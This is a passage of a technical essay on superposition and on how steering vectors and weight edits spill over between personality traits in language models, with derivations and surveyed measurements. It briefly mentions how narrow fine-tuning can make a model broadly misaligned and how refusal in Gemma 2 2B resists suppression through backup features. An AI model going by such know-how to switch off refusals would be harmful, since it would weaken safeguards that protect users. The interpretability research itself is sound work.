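Fifty traits with a dimension each would take up 1.2% of a space with 4,096 dimensions. That seems feasible, and Gemma 2 2B already uses a larger share of its space for dense signals. The figures that Sun and colleagues report imply about 105 dense latents in its last layer, which occupy roughly 50 to 105 of its 2,304 dimensions (2 to 5%), depending on how many form opposed pairs. Traits may also need fewer than one dimension each, since Lu and colleagues found that the vectors for 240 traits lay mostly along a few axes.

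A dedicated dimension still displaces other features. In the word experiment by Prieto and colleagues, a layer with 800 dimensions stored 4,595 words reasonably well, or 5.7 per dimension. At that rate, 50 dedicated dimensions displace about 290 words. Large language models probably pack their features much more densely. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but even with 16,000 dimensions there would be 1,000 latents per dimension, so giving 50 traits their own dimensions would displace 50,000 latents.

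The number of latents could overstate or understate the number of features in the model. Dorrell shows that autoencoders keep splitting features into finer ones as they get wider. But even 16 million latents missed a good deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. They also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same accuracy.

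Fortunately, the tradeoff does not depend on how many rare features exist, only on how many are active at once. Suppose that A equally important rare features are active on an average token. If the network gives up one of its 4,096 dimensions and drops the features stored there, the loss rises by about A/4,096 times a third of a rare feature's importance. If it drops an always-active trait with evenly spread levels between −1 and 1, the loss rises by a third of the trait's importance. The trait therefore deserves the dimension if

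importance of the trait / importance of a rare feature > A / 4,096

Delisle and Tan allowed their autoencoders 64 active features. With that many, the trait needs only a sixty-fourth of a rare feature's importance. The true number is probably higher, because the autoencoders left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. With 400 active features, the trait would need about a tenth of a rare feature's importance.

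The network can also keep all its rare features by packing them more tightly. The average squared overlap between random directions is one divided by the number of dimensions, so losing 50 of 4,096 dimensions raises it by only 1.2%.

Importance here means a feature's benefit per token, and it is uncertain whether a trait has even a tenth of the importance of a rare feature. After "Martin Luther", a feature for the civil rights leader makes "King" far more likely as the next word. Knowing that the writer is agreeable slightly changes the odds of the next word in many places, but has no effect in most. A trait's importance could therefore be very small even though the trait determines how a whole conversation goes. If it is too small, the model should not represent the trait, or should represent only a broad axis that several traits share.

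### Predicted storage

The table combines these results with the earlier ones on density, kurtosis and co-activation. "Locally orthogonal" means at right angles to the features that are active at the same time, but not to all others. The tracked traits in the table are two-sided and important enough to keep. The same trait can belong in different rows for different models or for different layers of one model.

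| Behaviour of the trait | Predicted storage | Likely sign in a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked, and independent of other traits | Dedicated dimension | Two opposed latents, each active on up to half of all tokens |
| Tracked and correlated with other traits, in a model that has to tell them apart | Locally orthogonal | A separate opposed pair for each trait, possibly mixed |
| Tracked and correlated with other traits, in a model whose directions follow which words and contexts occur together | Overlapping with related traits, even with ample space | Opposed pairs with similar directions |
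| Tracked and correlated with other traits, where the differences hardly affect prediction | Merged | One opposed pair for several traits |
| Occasional | Locally orthogonal within a passage, and overlapping with features from unrelated passages | Latents that are rarely active |
| Constant in all text | Held in the bias | No latent |
| Constant in the assistant, but different in other speakers | Merged with a direction for the assistant speaking | A latent or opposed pair that changes with the speaker |
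| Constant, with rare exceptions | Usual level held in the bias, exceptions overlapping with other rare features | A rarely active latent for the exceptions |

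## How adding to one direction changes other traits

Adding to a trait's direction also changes the readings of other features, unless the trait has a dedicated dimension. We can calculate the size of these changes if we assume, as in the toy model, that the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it.

### The change in a second trait

Call the direction of the edited trait vᵢ and the direction of another trait vⱼ, both with length one, and let c be their dot product. The edit turns the activation vector h into h′ = h + αvᵢ. The readout of the second trait is then

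vⱼ·h′ = vⱼ·h + αc

Raising one trait by α changes another by αc, where c is the overlap between their directions. If agreeableness and cheerfulness have an overlap of 0.5, raising agreeableness by 2 raises cheerfulness by 1. If agreeableness and bluntness have an overlap of −0.3, the same edit lowers bluntness by 0.6.

The change doesn't depend on h, so it is the same on every token. The ratio of the unwanted change to the wanted one is always c, so a gentler edit causes less spillover but is no more selective. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) make this point about value directions in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*.

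The effects of editing several traits add up. Suppose five trait directions all overlap with each other by 0.5, and a developer adds all five at strength 1. Each trait rises by 1 from its own direction and by 0.5 from each of the other four, for a total of 3. The table of dot products used in these sums is called the Gram matrix, G.

Adding to one direction changes the reading along any direction that overlaps with it, and packing overlap and correlational overlap of the same size change it equally. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes a well-known case from word embeddings, where the direction for gender overlaps with directions for professions, so subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "nurse". This overlap presumably comes from correlations in the training text.

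### What the ReLU lets through

In the toy model, the final reading is ReLU(vⱼ·h + b), and a negative bias b removes small false readings. Suppose b is −0.1, and a developer makes an edit of strength 2 along a direction that overlaps by 0.05 with each of two other features. One represents legal contracts and is active on 1% of tokens, and the other represents caution and is active on 90%. Both have the value 0.6 when active. The edit adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to each reading before the bias and the ReLU are applied.

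| State of the feature | Reading before the edit | Reading after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 | 0 |
| Active | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The ReLU removes the interference when a feature is inactive and lets all of it through when the feature is active. Averaged over all tokens, the contracts feature rises by 0.001 and the caution feature by 0.09. Even small overlaps therefore affect a dense trait on nearly every input. During training, a network can adjust its biases to the interference that normally occurs, but nothing compensates for a vector added after training.

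A strong edit removes most of this difference. At a strength of 10, the spill is 0.5, well above what the bias can cut off, so the contracts feature reads 0.4 on tokens unrelated to contracts. Its average rise is 0.40, not far below the 0.49 for caution. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained had only a slight negative bias, so even fairly gentle edits might cause more spill than the bias can cut off.

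When the overlap is negative, an edit of any strength lowers active features but leaves inactive ones at zero. For example, if the overlap is −0.05, an edit of strength 10 lowers an active feature from 0.5 to 0.

Caution may also be a two-sided trait, with recklessness as its negative half. Suppose it is always active, with levels spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model reads the two halves with opposed readouts that each have a bias of −0.1. A spill of 0.1 would then shift the trait by 0.09 on average, or nine tenths of the spill.

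Editing one feature is more likely to affect an overlapping feature when the overlap comes from correlation than when it comes from packing. If the overlap comes from packing, when a developer edits one feature in a text where it belongs, the other is usually inactive, and the ReLU can remove a small change to it. Correlated features are often active together, so raising agreeableness in a friendly reply will usually change cheerfulness as well.

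### Leaving chosen traits unchanged

To raise agreeableness without raising cheerfulness, a developer can add only the part of the agreeableness direction that is at right angles to cheerfulness:

g = vᵢ − c vⱼ

The dot product of g with the cheerfulness direction vⱼ is c − c = 0, so adding g doesn't change the cheerfulness reading. The dot product of g with the agreeableness direction is 1 − c², so raising agreeableness by α means adding α/(1 − c²) times g. Since g has length √(1 − c²), this step has length α/√(1 − c²).

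Suppose agreeableness points along (1, 0) and cheerfulness along (0.5, 0.87), which gives an overlap of 0.5. Adding (1, 0) raises agreeableness by 1 and cheerfulness by 0.5. Adding (1, −0.58) also raises agreeableness by 1 but leaves cheerfulness unchanged, because its two contributions to cheerfulness, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel. This second vector has length 1.15, compared with 1 for the first.

The next table gives the cost at other overlaps. Its figures are calculations from the formula, not measurements.

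| Overlap between the two traits | Step needed for the same rise, relative to a plain edit | Rise if the step keeps its original length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.14 |

The same method works for more traits, as long as their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Pan and colleagues write the desired changes as a list w and add the directions in the amounts given by G⁻¹w. The developer can protect a trait by including it with a desired change of zero, or raise two values together by setting a positive change for each.

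Protecting more traits need not require a much longer step. If every pair of directions has an overlap of 0.5, we can calculate that protecting four other traits takes a step 1.29 times as long as the plain edit, and protecting any number of them takes a step at most about 1.41 times as long. The increase is limited because the overlap comes from a single component that all the directions share, and the edit mainly has to avoid that component. At overlaps of 0.9, protecting four traits takes a step 2.84 times as long as the plain edit.

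Measured directions can overlap about this much. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Pan and colleagues estimated directions for four values relevant to climate debates: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and concern for future generations. The social justice direction had overlaps of 0.54, 0.77 and 0.87 with the other three. Raising social justice alone required adding the four vectors in the amounts given by G⁻¹w, which had a combined size of 5.86, compared with 1 for a plain edit. The four vectors largely cancel, so the edit is smaller than this figure suggests. From the published overlaps, we can calculate that their sum is about 2.2 times as long as the plain edit.

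Pan and colleagues also describe replacing G with G + βI, which allows some spill but makes the step smaller. With β = 0.1, concern for future generations rises by 0.23 for each unit of social justice, compared with 0.87 under the plain edit. We calculate that the step needed for the same rise in social justice is 1.8 times as large as the plain edit's, down from 2.2 times with G alone.

A longer step also disturbs features not on the list. For features in random directions, the average squared unintended change grows with the square of the step's length, so it rises by a third at an overlap of 0.5 and more than fivefold at 0.9. The longer step also magnifies errors in the estimated directions. If the estimate for cheerfulness is off by five degrees in the worst direction, the corrected edit still changes cheerfulness by 0.10 per unit of agreeableness at an overlap of 0.5, and by 0.20 at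 0.9. Both changes are still much smaller than those from the plain edit.

Adding to a direction may have only a small effect on text quality. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate fluency from 1 to 5, answers averaged 4.16 without edits, 3.98 with plain edits and 4.00 with corrected edits.

### When spillover has to go somewhere

If the model has merged two traits, they have the same direction and their overlap c is 1. No vector can then raise one without the other, because the model has not stored the difference between them. This case is easy to miss because two estimates of a merged direction will differ slightly when they come from different texts. Their overlap might be 0.99, and the formula would then give a step seven times as long, along a difference that is only noise.

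Once features outnumber dimensions, it is also impossible to change one feature without changing any others, unless that feature has a dedicated dimension. The added vector would have to be at right angles to all the other features' directions, and normally only the zero vector is. For the same reason, rock can't have a perfect readout. When features outnumber dimensions, the Gram matrix of all the features, WᵀW, has no inverse, which is how Elhage and colleagues define superposition.

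Protecting one feature from an edit can increase the change in another. In the rock, paper and scissors example, a plain edit that raises rock by 1 lowers paper and scissors by 0.5 each. An edit at right angles to paper that also raises rock by 1 leaves paper unchanged but lowers scissors by 1. This doubles the sum of the squared changes to paper and scissors from 0.5 to 1.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the displaced spill can spread over many features, so each may receive very little. The earlier example suggests that a developer could keep spill out of the dense traits entirely and let the rare features absorb it, since the ReLU removes small spills from inactive features.

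*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that allows a similar choice. For each feature that the edit should not affect, the measure takes the dot product of the feature's direction with the change in activations, squares it, and averages the results over features. It can also weight each feature by its average squared activation. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this weight is a third of the feature's density, so caution counts 90 times as much as the contracts feature.

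The method that Nguyen and colleagues recommend uses the activations directly, so it needs no list of features. It measures how large ordinary activations are along each direction, which also accounts for features that are active together. It then looks for the edit with the least weighted damage among all edits that preserve the activation's length and reach a chosen alignment with the target. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the measured damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. This is only modest support for the particular weights, because stronger edits should increase the damage and reduce accuracy under almost any weighting.

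### Orthogonal to each other, but not to the traits

Researchers often try to prevent spillover by making the steering vectors orthogonal, or at right angles, to one another before adding them. This does not make the vectors orthogonal to the original trait directions, so if the model reads traits along those directions, adding a vector for one trait can still change others.

The best-known method is Gram–Schmidt. It keeps the first vector unchanged, removes from the second whatever lies along the first, removes from the third whatever lies along the first two, and so on. An edit with the first vector therefore causes as much spillover as before. The last vector causes none, because it is orthogonal to all the other original directions. With five traits, a developer could get five vectors that cause no spillover by running the procedure five times, with a different trait last each time, but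 those vectors would not be orthogonal to one another.

Löwdin's symmetric method treats all the vectors equally. In *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, Torun (2025) explains that two vectors at an angle θ both turn outwards by the same angle β, until θ + 2β = 90°. At an overlap of 0.5, θ is 60° and each vector turns by 15°. The new agreeableness vector is then 75° from the original cheerfulness vector. The cosine of 75° is about 0.26, so roughly half the overlap remains.

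We can calculate the readings that result from adding one vector of length one:

| Vector added | Rise in its own trait, overlap 0.5 | Change in the other trait | Rise in its own trait, overlap 0.9 | Change in the other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original direction | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gram–Schmidt, first vector | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gram–Schmidt, second vector | 0.87 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
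| Löwdin | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

For any number of traits, let the columns of a matrix S be the original directions, and let G be the matrix of their dot products with each other. *LOCU* (2026) gives Löwdin's vectors as SG^(−1/2). Their dot products with the original directions form the matrix G^(1/2), which has nonzero off-diagonal entries unless the original directions were already orthogonal. The spill-free vectors are SG⁻¹, and their dot products with the original directions are 1 for the matching trait and 0 for the rest. Löwdin's method leaves some spill because it solves a different problem. As Torun notes, it finds the orthonormal set closest to the original vectors.

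The difference matters for interpreting experiments. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) applied both methods to Big Five steering vectors and still found large changes in other traits, but the linear picture predicts some spillover from those vectors anyway.

### If the model reads traits along other directions

These results all assume that each trait's readout is its original direction. With any readout, adding a vector changes the trait's reading by the dot product of that vector and the readout.

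Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows why the cosine between two trait directions isn't enough to determine how much adding to one changes the other trait. One can stretch or skew a layer's activations with any invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that read them, and the network's output stays the same. When Cain did this to a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the cosines between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average, while the predictions did not change. The dot product between a trait's readout and an added vector also stays the same if one transforms both accordingly. That dot product determines how much the addition changes the trait, and the cosine between the two trait directions is only a proxy for it.

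The substitute can be badly wrong. Suppose the directions of agreeableness and cheerfulness overlap by 0.5, but the model reads each trait at right angles to the direction of the other, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Adding the plain agreeableness direction then causes no spillover. Adding the corrected vector g, however, lowers cheerfulness by half as much as it raises agreeableness, because g contains a negative amount of the cheerfulness direction. Comparing how plain and corrected edits affect behaviour is therefore also a way to find the readout directions.

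Pan and colleagues estimated value directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. The first took the average difference between activations with and without an instruction to emphasise the value. The second used a probe, a classifier that detects whether a question involves the value. The two directions for the same value had cosine similarities of only 0.01 to 0.09, compared with an average of about 0.012 for random directions. This could mean that the model reads and stores values along quite different directions. But a question about social justice differs from an answer that emphasises it, so the two methods may have found different features.

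Even if a probe found the readout, its direction might not be the best one to add. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, studied the last layer, where the softmax function turns activations into probabilities for the next token. After "He is my", an edit from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Adding the probe's direction can also make "friend" more likely, because equal distances between activations do not produce equal changes in probability. Park and colleagues prove that a different edit, which adds the probe's direction to the probability-weighted average of the output vectors, changes the rest of the distribution as little as possible under their assumptions. In Gemma-3-4B, adding the probe's direction to the activation to turn "maintain" into "maintains" also moved a good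 deal of probability to the unrelated word "to" at intermediate strengths, while their edit moved it directly between the two verb forms. Their proof covers only representations that feed into a softmax, but developers usually edit traits in earlier layers.

The readout formula is exact at the edited layer for an edit of any size, but the edit's effects in later layers are not proportional to its size. Pan and colleagues found that a linear approximation of the effect on the text was accurate only when the added vector was less than 1% as long as the activation vector. Edits that noticeably changed the answers needed a vector about 15% as long.

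## How much spillover is unavoidable

A steering vector changes every token, but many weight edits target a single fact. An exact formula gives how far such an edit spreads to other facts. When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, the same mathematics gives a lower limit on the overlap between them, and for traits this limit is very low.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Every layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, whose last step multiplies a vector k by a weight matrix W. One can treat this step as a memory. The vector k, called a key, identifies a subject, such as the actress Danielle Darrieux. The product Wk, called a value, contains what the model has stored about her, such as her mother tongue, French. ROME, an editing method from 2022, gives one key kₑ a new value and changes the values of all other keys as little as possible, measured by the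 total squared change.

If δ is the desired change in the value of kₑ, the new matrix is

W′ = W + δ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over all stored keys, and it records how much the keys vary in each direction. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked out what this edit does to the other facts. Editing key kᵢ changes the value of key kⱼ by δ times the coefficient

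p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

At p = 0 the other fact stays as it was, and at p = 1 it receives the whole change.

The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. For the first key, C⁻¹k is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the second key. So p is 0, and the edit does not spill over to the second key even though the keys overlap. The same correction protects cheerfulness when a developer adds only part of the agreeableness direction.

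With a third key, (0, 1), C⁻¹k for the first key becomes (0.82, −0.24). Its dot product with the second key is 0.30 and with the first key 0.82, so p for the second key is 0.30/0.82, or about 0.37. For the third key, p is about −0.29. In a plane, no edit to the first key can be at right angles to both of the others, so the formula gives the best compromise. The coefficient also depends on which fact is edited. If the second key is edited instead, the first receives 0.60 of the change.

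Whitening the keys makes this easier to picture. It multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which shrinks the directions in which the keys vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the keys are spread equally in all directions. The coefficient p is the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the whitened key being edited. If there are only two keys in a plane, whitening puts them at right angles unless they lie on one line, but three keys in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other.

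### Measurements on stored facts

Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that clearly were not, and a few were very large. In Llama 3 8B, the angles between facts' activations clustered around 90 degrees after whitening but not before. Cosines between the original activations can therefore be a poor guide to how much a weight edit will affect other facts.

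Interference decreased with model size. The 20th-largest value among the 16,256 ordered pairs in the first layer was 0.61 in the smallest GPT-2 model, 0.53 and 0.35 in the next two sizes, and 0.07 in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues instead used the kurtosis of the p values, which tended to rise with size in three model families. This kurtosis is calculated from a set of overlaps, not from a feature's activity, and a few pairs at 1.00 can raise it greatly, so the lists of largest values are easier to interpret.

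The meaning of the largest values is less certain. In GPT-J, p was 1.00 for seven pairs, including the Russians Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. The next-highest value was 0.13. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model stores closely related facts together. A simpler explanation is that the two names in each of the seven pairs end with the same token, which is where they took the key. GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so it receives only the current token, and two names with the same last token have the same key.

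Spillover from successive edits adds up. If each edit has a p of 0.01 for some unrelated fact, 100 edits change that fact by δ when all the effects have the same sign, but by only about 0.1δ when the signs are random. Hu and colleagues describe severe damage from ROME and its successor MEMIT after dozens or hundreds of edits. Since the p values they measured average about zero, random accumulation alone seems too weak to explain the damage. The few large overlaps, or effects in later layers, probably contribute.

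### Later attempts to prevent the damage

Newer editors try to protect old facts from any change. A 2025 method called AlphaEdit restricts each update to the null space of the protected keys, the directions at right angles to all of them. If the null space is exact, the update doesn't alter those facts. But once the protected keys span all the dimensions, no such directions remain, and the method must instead use directions in which the keys have only small components.

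*BetaEdit* (2026) measured changes to old knowledge over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. The changes kept growing under AlphaEdit and were often larger than under MEMIT, which doesn't restrict edits to a null space. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the null space being approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that editors estimate it from a limited sample of keys. *EvoEdit* (2025) recalculates the null space as edits accumulate, which keeps new edits from disturbing earlier ones for up to 10,000 edits, but it still starts from an estimate of what the model knew before. Choosing better keys is another approach. For edits to long passages, *AnyEdit++* (2026) splits the text at surprising words, which brings the keys of successive pieces closer to right angles, so that one piece overwrites less of another.

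Spillover also depends on the size of the change. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on invented facts about 2,048 entities, arranged in three unrelated circular orders. Each fact gave the entity a few places away from another in one of the circles. They then used ROME, a model-editing method, to insert false facts. Accuracy on relations the edit was supposed to preserve fell by 2 percentage points when the false answer was one place from the true one, by 67 points when it was two places away, and by 75 when it was three.

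At three places, accuracy fell about as much for the other two circles as for the edited one. The researchers had drawn up the circles independently, so the damage can't be explained by related meanings. The edits also distorted the circular arrangement of the entities inside the network. In a set of edits that corrected mistakes, the amount of distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Editing false facts about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B Instruct had a similar but milder effect, with scores on a general reasoning test declining gradually as the edits moved further from the truth. Nishi and colleagues suspect that superposition makes unrelated facts vulnerable to such damage, but they did not vary superposition separately.

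The formula for p makes spillover proportional to δ, which fits a gradual decline. The jump from 2 to 67 points could still be consistent with the formula, because an answer stays correct until the error passes some threshold. If dispositions behave similarly, several traits could seem unaffected by a moderate edit but change suddenly under a slightly stronger one.

### From facts to dispositions

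The coefficient p only covers which contexts an edit reaches. To find out which traits change there, we also need the readout rⱼ of each trait. In a context with key k, an edit at kₑ changes the reading of trait j by

p(kₑ, k) × (rⱼ·δ)

A factual edit should have p near zero on unrelated text. For example, changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should affect only sentences about her. But p should be near 1 in emails, recipes and replies to complaints if the edit is meant to raise agreeableness in all of them. The first factor then does not reduce spillover, so cheerfulness stays unchanged only if its readout is orthogonal to δ. If p is exactly 1 on every token, the edit adds the same vector everywhere and amounts to permanent steering.

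Another option is to specify a new value for each context separately. Once the number of independent keys equals the number of key dimensions, their values determine the whole matrix, leaving no freedom to protect anything else. Fact editing works as well as it does because a single fact uses so little of that freedom.

Spillover is also smaller when the subject is rare. If C is an average over tokens rather than a sum, the mean of p² over the text used to compute C is 1 divided by the squared length of the whitened key. An unusual name has a long whitened key, so it hardly affects ordinary text. A key that resembles much of ordinary text affects a lot of it, and this is the likely case for a disposition, because the contexts that call for one are mostly ordinary.

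Researchers have nevertheless applied fact editors to dispositions. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME and other methods on moral judgments, mainly in GPT2-XL, and *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) did so for ethical behavior. In *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (2025), a variant of ROME generally changed personality more than MEMIT. The paper attributes this to MEMIT enforcing one fact across contexts, while an outgoing personality can appear in sentences as different as "I enjoy meeting new people" and "Being around others energizes me". This fits the distinction between contexts and traits, but MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, which could matter just as much.

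A disposition may not have a single location to edit. Ivanov and colleagues cite work on refusal in Gemma 2 2B in which researchers had to switch off 2,538 autoencoder features to control the behavior, and backup features became active when others were suppressed.

The effects of ordinary fine-tuning also spread through overlaps, but no formula as simple as p describes this spread. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 derivation by Minegishi and colleagues in which training that strengthens one feature also strengthens features whose directions overlap with it. The derivation predicts that narrow training data will make a model broadly misaligned if the features in that data lie close to harmful ones. Measurements in three sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B followed this pattern.

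### The smallest possible overlap

If n unit vectors lie in m dimensions and n is larger than m, they can only get so close to being mutually perpendicular. The limit follows from their Gram matrix, the table of their dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/m. That sum equals the sum of all the squared dot products, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves a total squared overlap of at least n(n − m)/m.

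Dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap, and the largest can't be smaller than the average. So

largest |cosine| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. For rock, paper and scissors it is 1/2, which equals their overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that an arrangement reaches the bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine and the directions cover the space evenly.

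| Dimensions | Features | Smallest possible value of the largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.011 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.015 |
| 4,096 | 4,096,000 | 0.016 |
| 16,384 | 163,840 | 0.007 |

Once there are several times as many features as dimensions, adding more hardly changes the bound, because it never exceeds 1/√m. Stricter versions exist for extremely large numbers of features, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives the general formula. In 4,096 dimensions, the next version of the bound raises the limit to just about 0.019, and only when there are far more than eight million features.

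Weight edits have the same limit. The squared p values between the edited key and all n keys add up to 1/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ), and the denominators kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ add up to m over all keys. The root-mean-square p between different keys is therefore at least the Welch bound. For the three keys in the example, it is 0.53 and the bound is 0.50.

A network can keep overlap close to the minimum without finding the ideal arrangement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the directions as random, which gives a typical overlap of 1/√m, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. It concludes that editing one feature must disturb each of the others at about that rate. The largest overlap among 40,960 random directions would be about 0.1. An overlap of 0.5 would be 32 times the typical value, so random packing would practically never produce it.

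The bound makes spillover unavoidable in total, but not for any particular feature. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the squared unintended changes from an edit along one feature add up, on average, to nine times the squared intended change, spread over 40,959 other features. Making the edit orthogonal to 50 traits with random directions would leave all 50 unchanged and lengthen the step by less than 1%.

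A trait overlap far above 0.016 therefore needs an explanation other than lack of space. One possible explanation, unrelated to the traits themselves, is that estimated directions aren't spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions. Lu and colleagues found that a handful of axes accounted for most of the variation among roles. Random directions confined to 20 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.22. Researchers should compare trait overlaps with both the Welch bound and the overlaps between other directions estimated in the same way.

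A large overlap also doesn't guarantee spillover, since features with nearly the same direction can still have accurate readouts. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction in which all the directions contain the same added component and the readouts hardly respond to it. If all text with a marked personality shared such a component, the trait directions would look alike, but editing one might still leave the others unchanged.

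### How many features a layer can hold

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. With 100 active features of strength 1 and overlaps of 0.016, the interference in any one reading is typically about 0.16 if the signs are random, but about 1.6 if they are all the same. The number of features a layer can hold therefore depends on whether interference must stay low for every combination of active features or only for typical ones.

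Garg and colleagues proved that linear readouts that work for every combination of at most A active features, out of n, need roughly A² log n dimensions, up to constants and a factor of log A. An unrestricted decoder needs only about A log(n/A). Because n appears only in a logarithm, a layer can store exponentially many features, but with linear readouts, doubling the number of active features requires about four times as many dimensions. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout barely changes the lower bound.

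Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied when a ReLU readout can correctly identify which on–off features are active in a layer with m dimensions and n features. For random combinations of features with well-spread directions, it succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n active features. Guaranteeing success for every combination lowers the limit to about √m. With 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 features, these limits would be a few hundred and 64, ignoring constants.

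A layer may fit fewer features if it also has to compute with them. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers layers that test for combinations, such as whether several features are all active. Their capacity is still exponential in the number of dimensions per active feature, but it depends heavily on the bias of each test. If the bias places the threshold at the midpoint, the layer can handle only the fourth root of the number of features it could handle with the best bias, for example fewer than 200 instead of a billion.

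Dense traits add more interference than sparse features under all these bounds, because they count towards the number of active features on nearly every token. If 50 permanently active traits had random directions in the same space as the other features, the number of active features would rise from 100 to 150, and the typical interference in every reading would rise from 0.16 to 0.19. Giving the traits their own dimensions would avoid this increase.

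### Four sources of spillover

Ivanov and colleagues call packing overlap "incidental interference". Their other category, structural interference, needs to be divided further because its sources have different remedies.

| Source | Would a wider model help? | Would different data help? | Would a better edit help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing overlap | Yes | Hardly; other features would overlap instead | Yes, by moving the spill to rarely active features |
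| Correlational overlap | Only if the model has to keep the traits apart | Yes, if the traits occur separately more often | Yes, but the step gets longer |
| Merging | Yes, if the model then stores the difference | Yes, if the difference helps prediction | No |
| Labels that share meaning | No | No | Only by editing narrower features |

Quadrupling a model's width halves the typical packing overlap. Retraining can also reduce overlap at the same width if the model is above the floor. Miller and colleagues trained a 65,536-feature autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlapping directions, then fixed those directions and fine-tuned the language model around them. Stronger penalties reduced overlap and made edits more isolated without lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems. In one problem, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model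 wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer. All the training and testing used mathematics, with 20 active features per token, so the penalty's effect on a general assistant's performance is unknown.

Packing may not explain every overlap between apparently unrelated features. Gong, Lai and colleagues found in *Signal in the Noise* that pairs of features with distinct meanings but strong interference recur in models with different architectures and training. If models packed independent features arbitrarily, different pairs should overlap in each model, as in the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues. An overlap that recurs is more likely to come from the data, even when nobody can name the connection. Comparing trait overlaps across several separately trained models would be a good test for packing.

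Extra width removes correlational overlap in networks that only copy their input, but not in word embeddings. Changing the training text should reduce the overlap in both. For example, adding blunt but considerate letters, or cheerful refusals, would weaken the correlation between agreeableness and the traits that usually appear with it. Some of this overlap is constructive interference, so removing it could make the model worse at recognizing a trait.

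An edit can sometimes undo a correlation that further training introduced. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from text, using examples where gender predicted the answer perfectly. Marks and colleagues then switched off autoencoder features that a person had judged irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off the same number of random features had no effect. The language model evidently represented gender and profession separately enough for the edit to work.

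If a layer has merged two traits, no edit to that layer can separate them, but an earlier layer might still store their difference. If none does, separating them requires further training on text where one trait appears without the other, in a model with enough room to store both. More of the usual training data would not help, because the difference would still contribute little to prediction.

Some overlap between trait directions comes from the words people use for traits. Suppose a model represents trust, sympathy, dislike of conflict and generosity as four orthogonal features. One researcher defines agreeableness as an equal mixture of the first three, and another defines kindness as an equal mixture of the last three. The two directions have a cosine of 2/3 because they share two of their three components. This overlap would be the same in a model of any width, trained on any data.

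A developer could raise agreeableness without changing kindness by adding only the part of the agreeableness direction that is at right angles to the kindness direction. This edit would raise trust and slightly raise sympathy and dislike of conflict, but it would make the assistant noticeably less generous even though its kindness score stayed the same. A developer who wants the assistant to trust its users more would do better to edit trust directly. If the goal is agreeableness in the full sense, the accompanying rise in kindness is intended and shouldn't count as spillover.

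## Tests on personality traits

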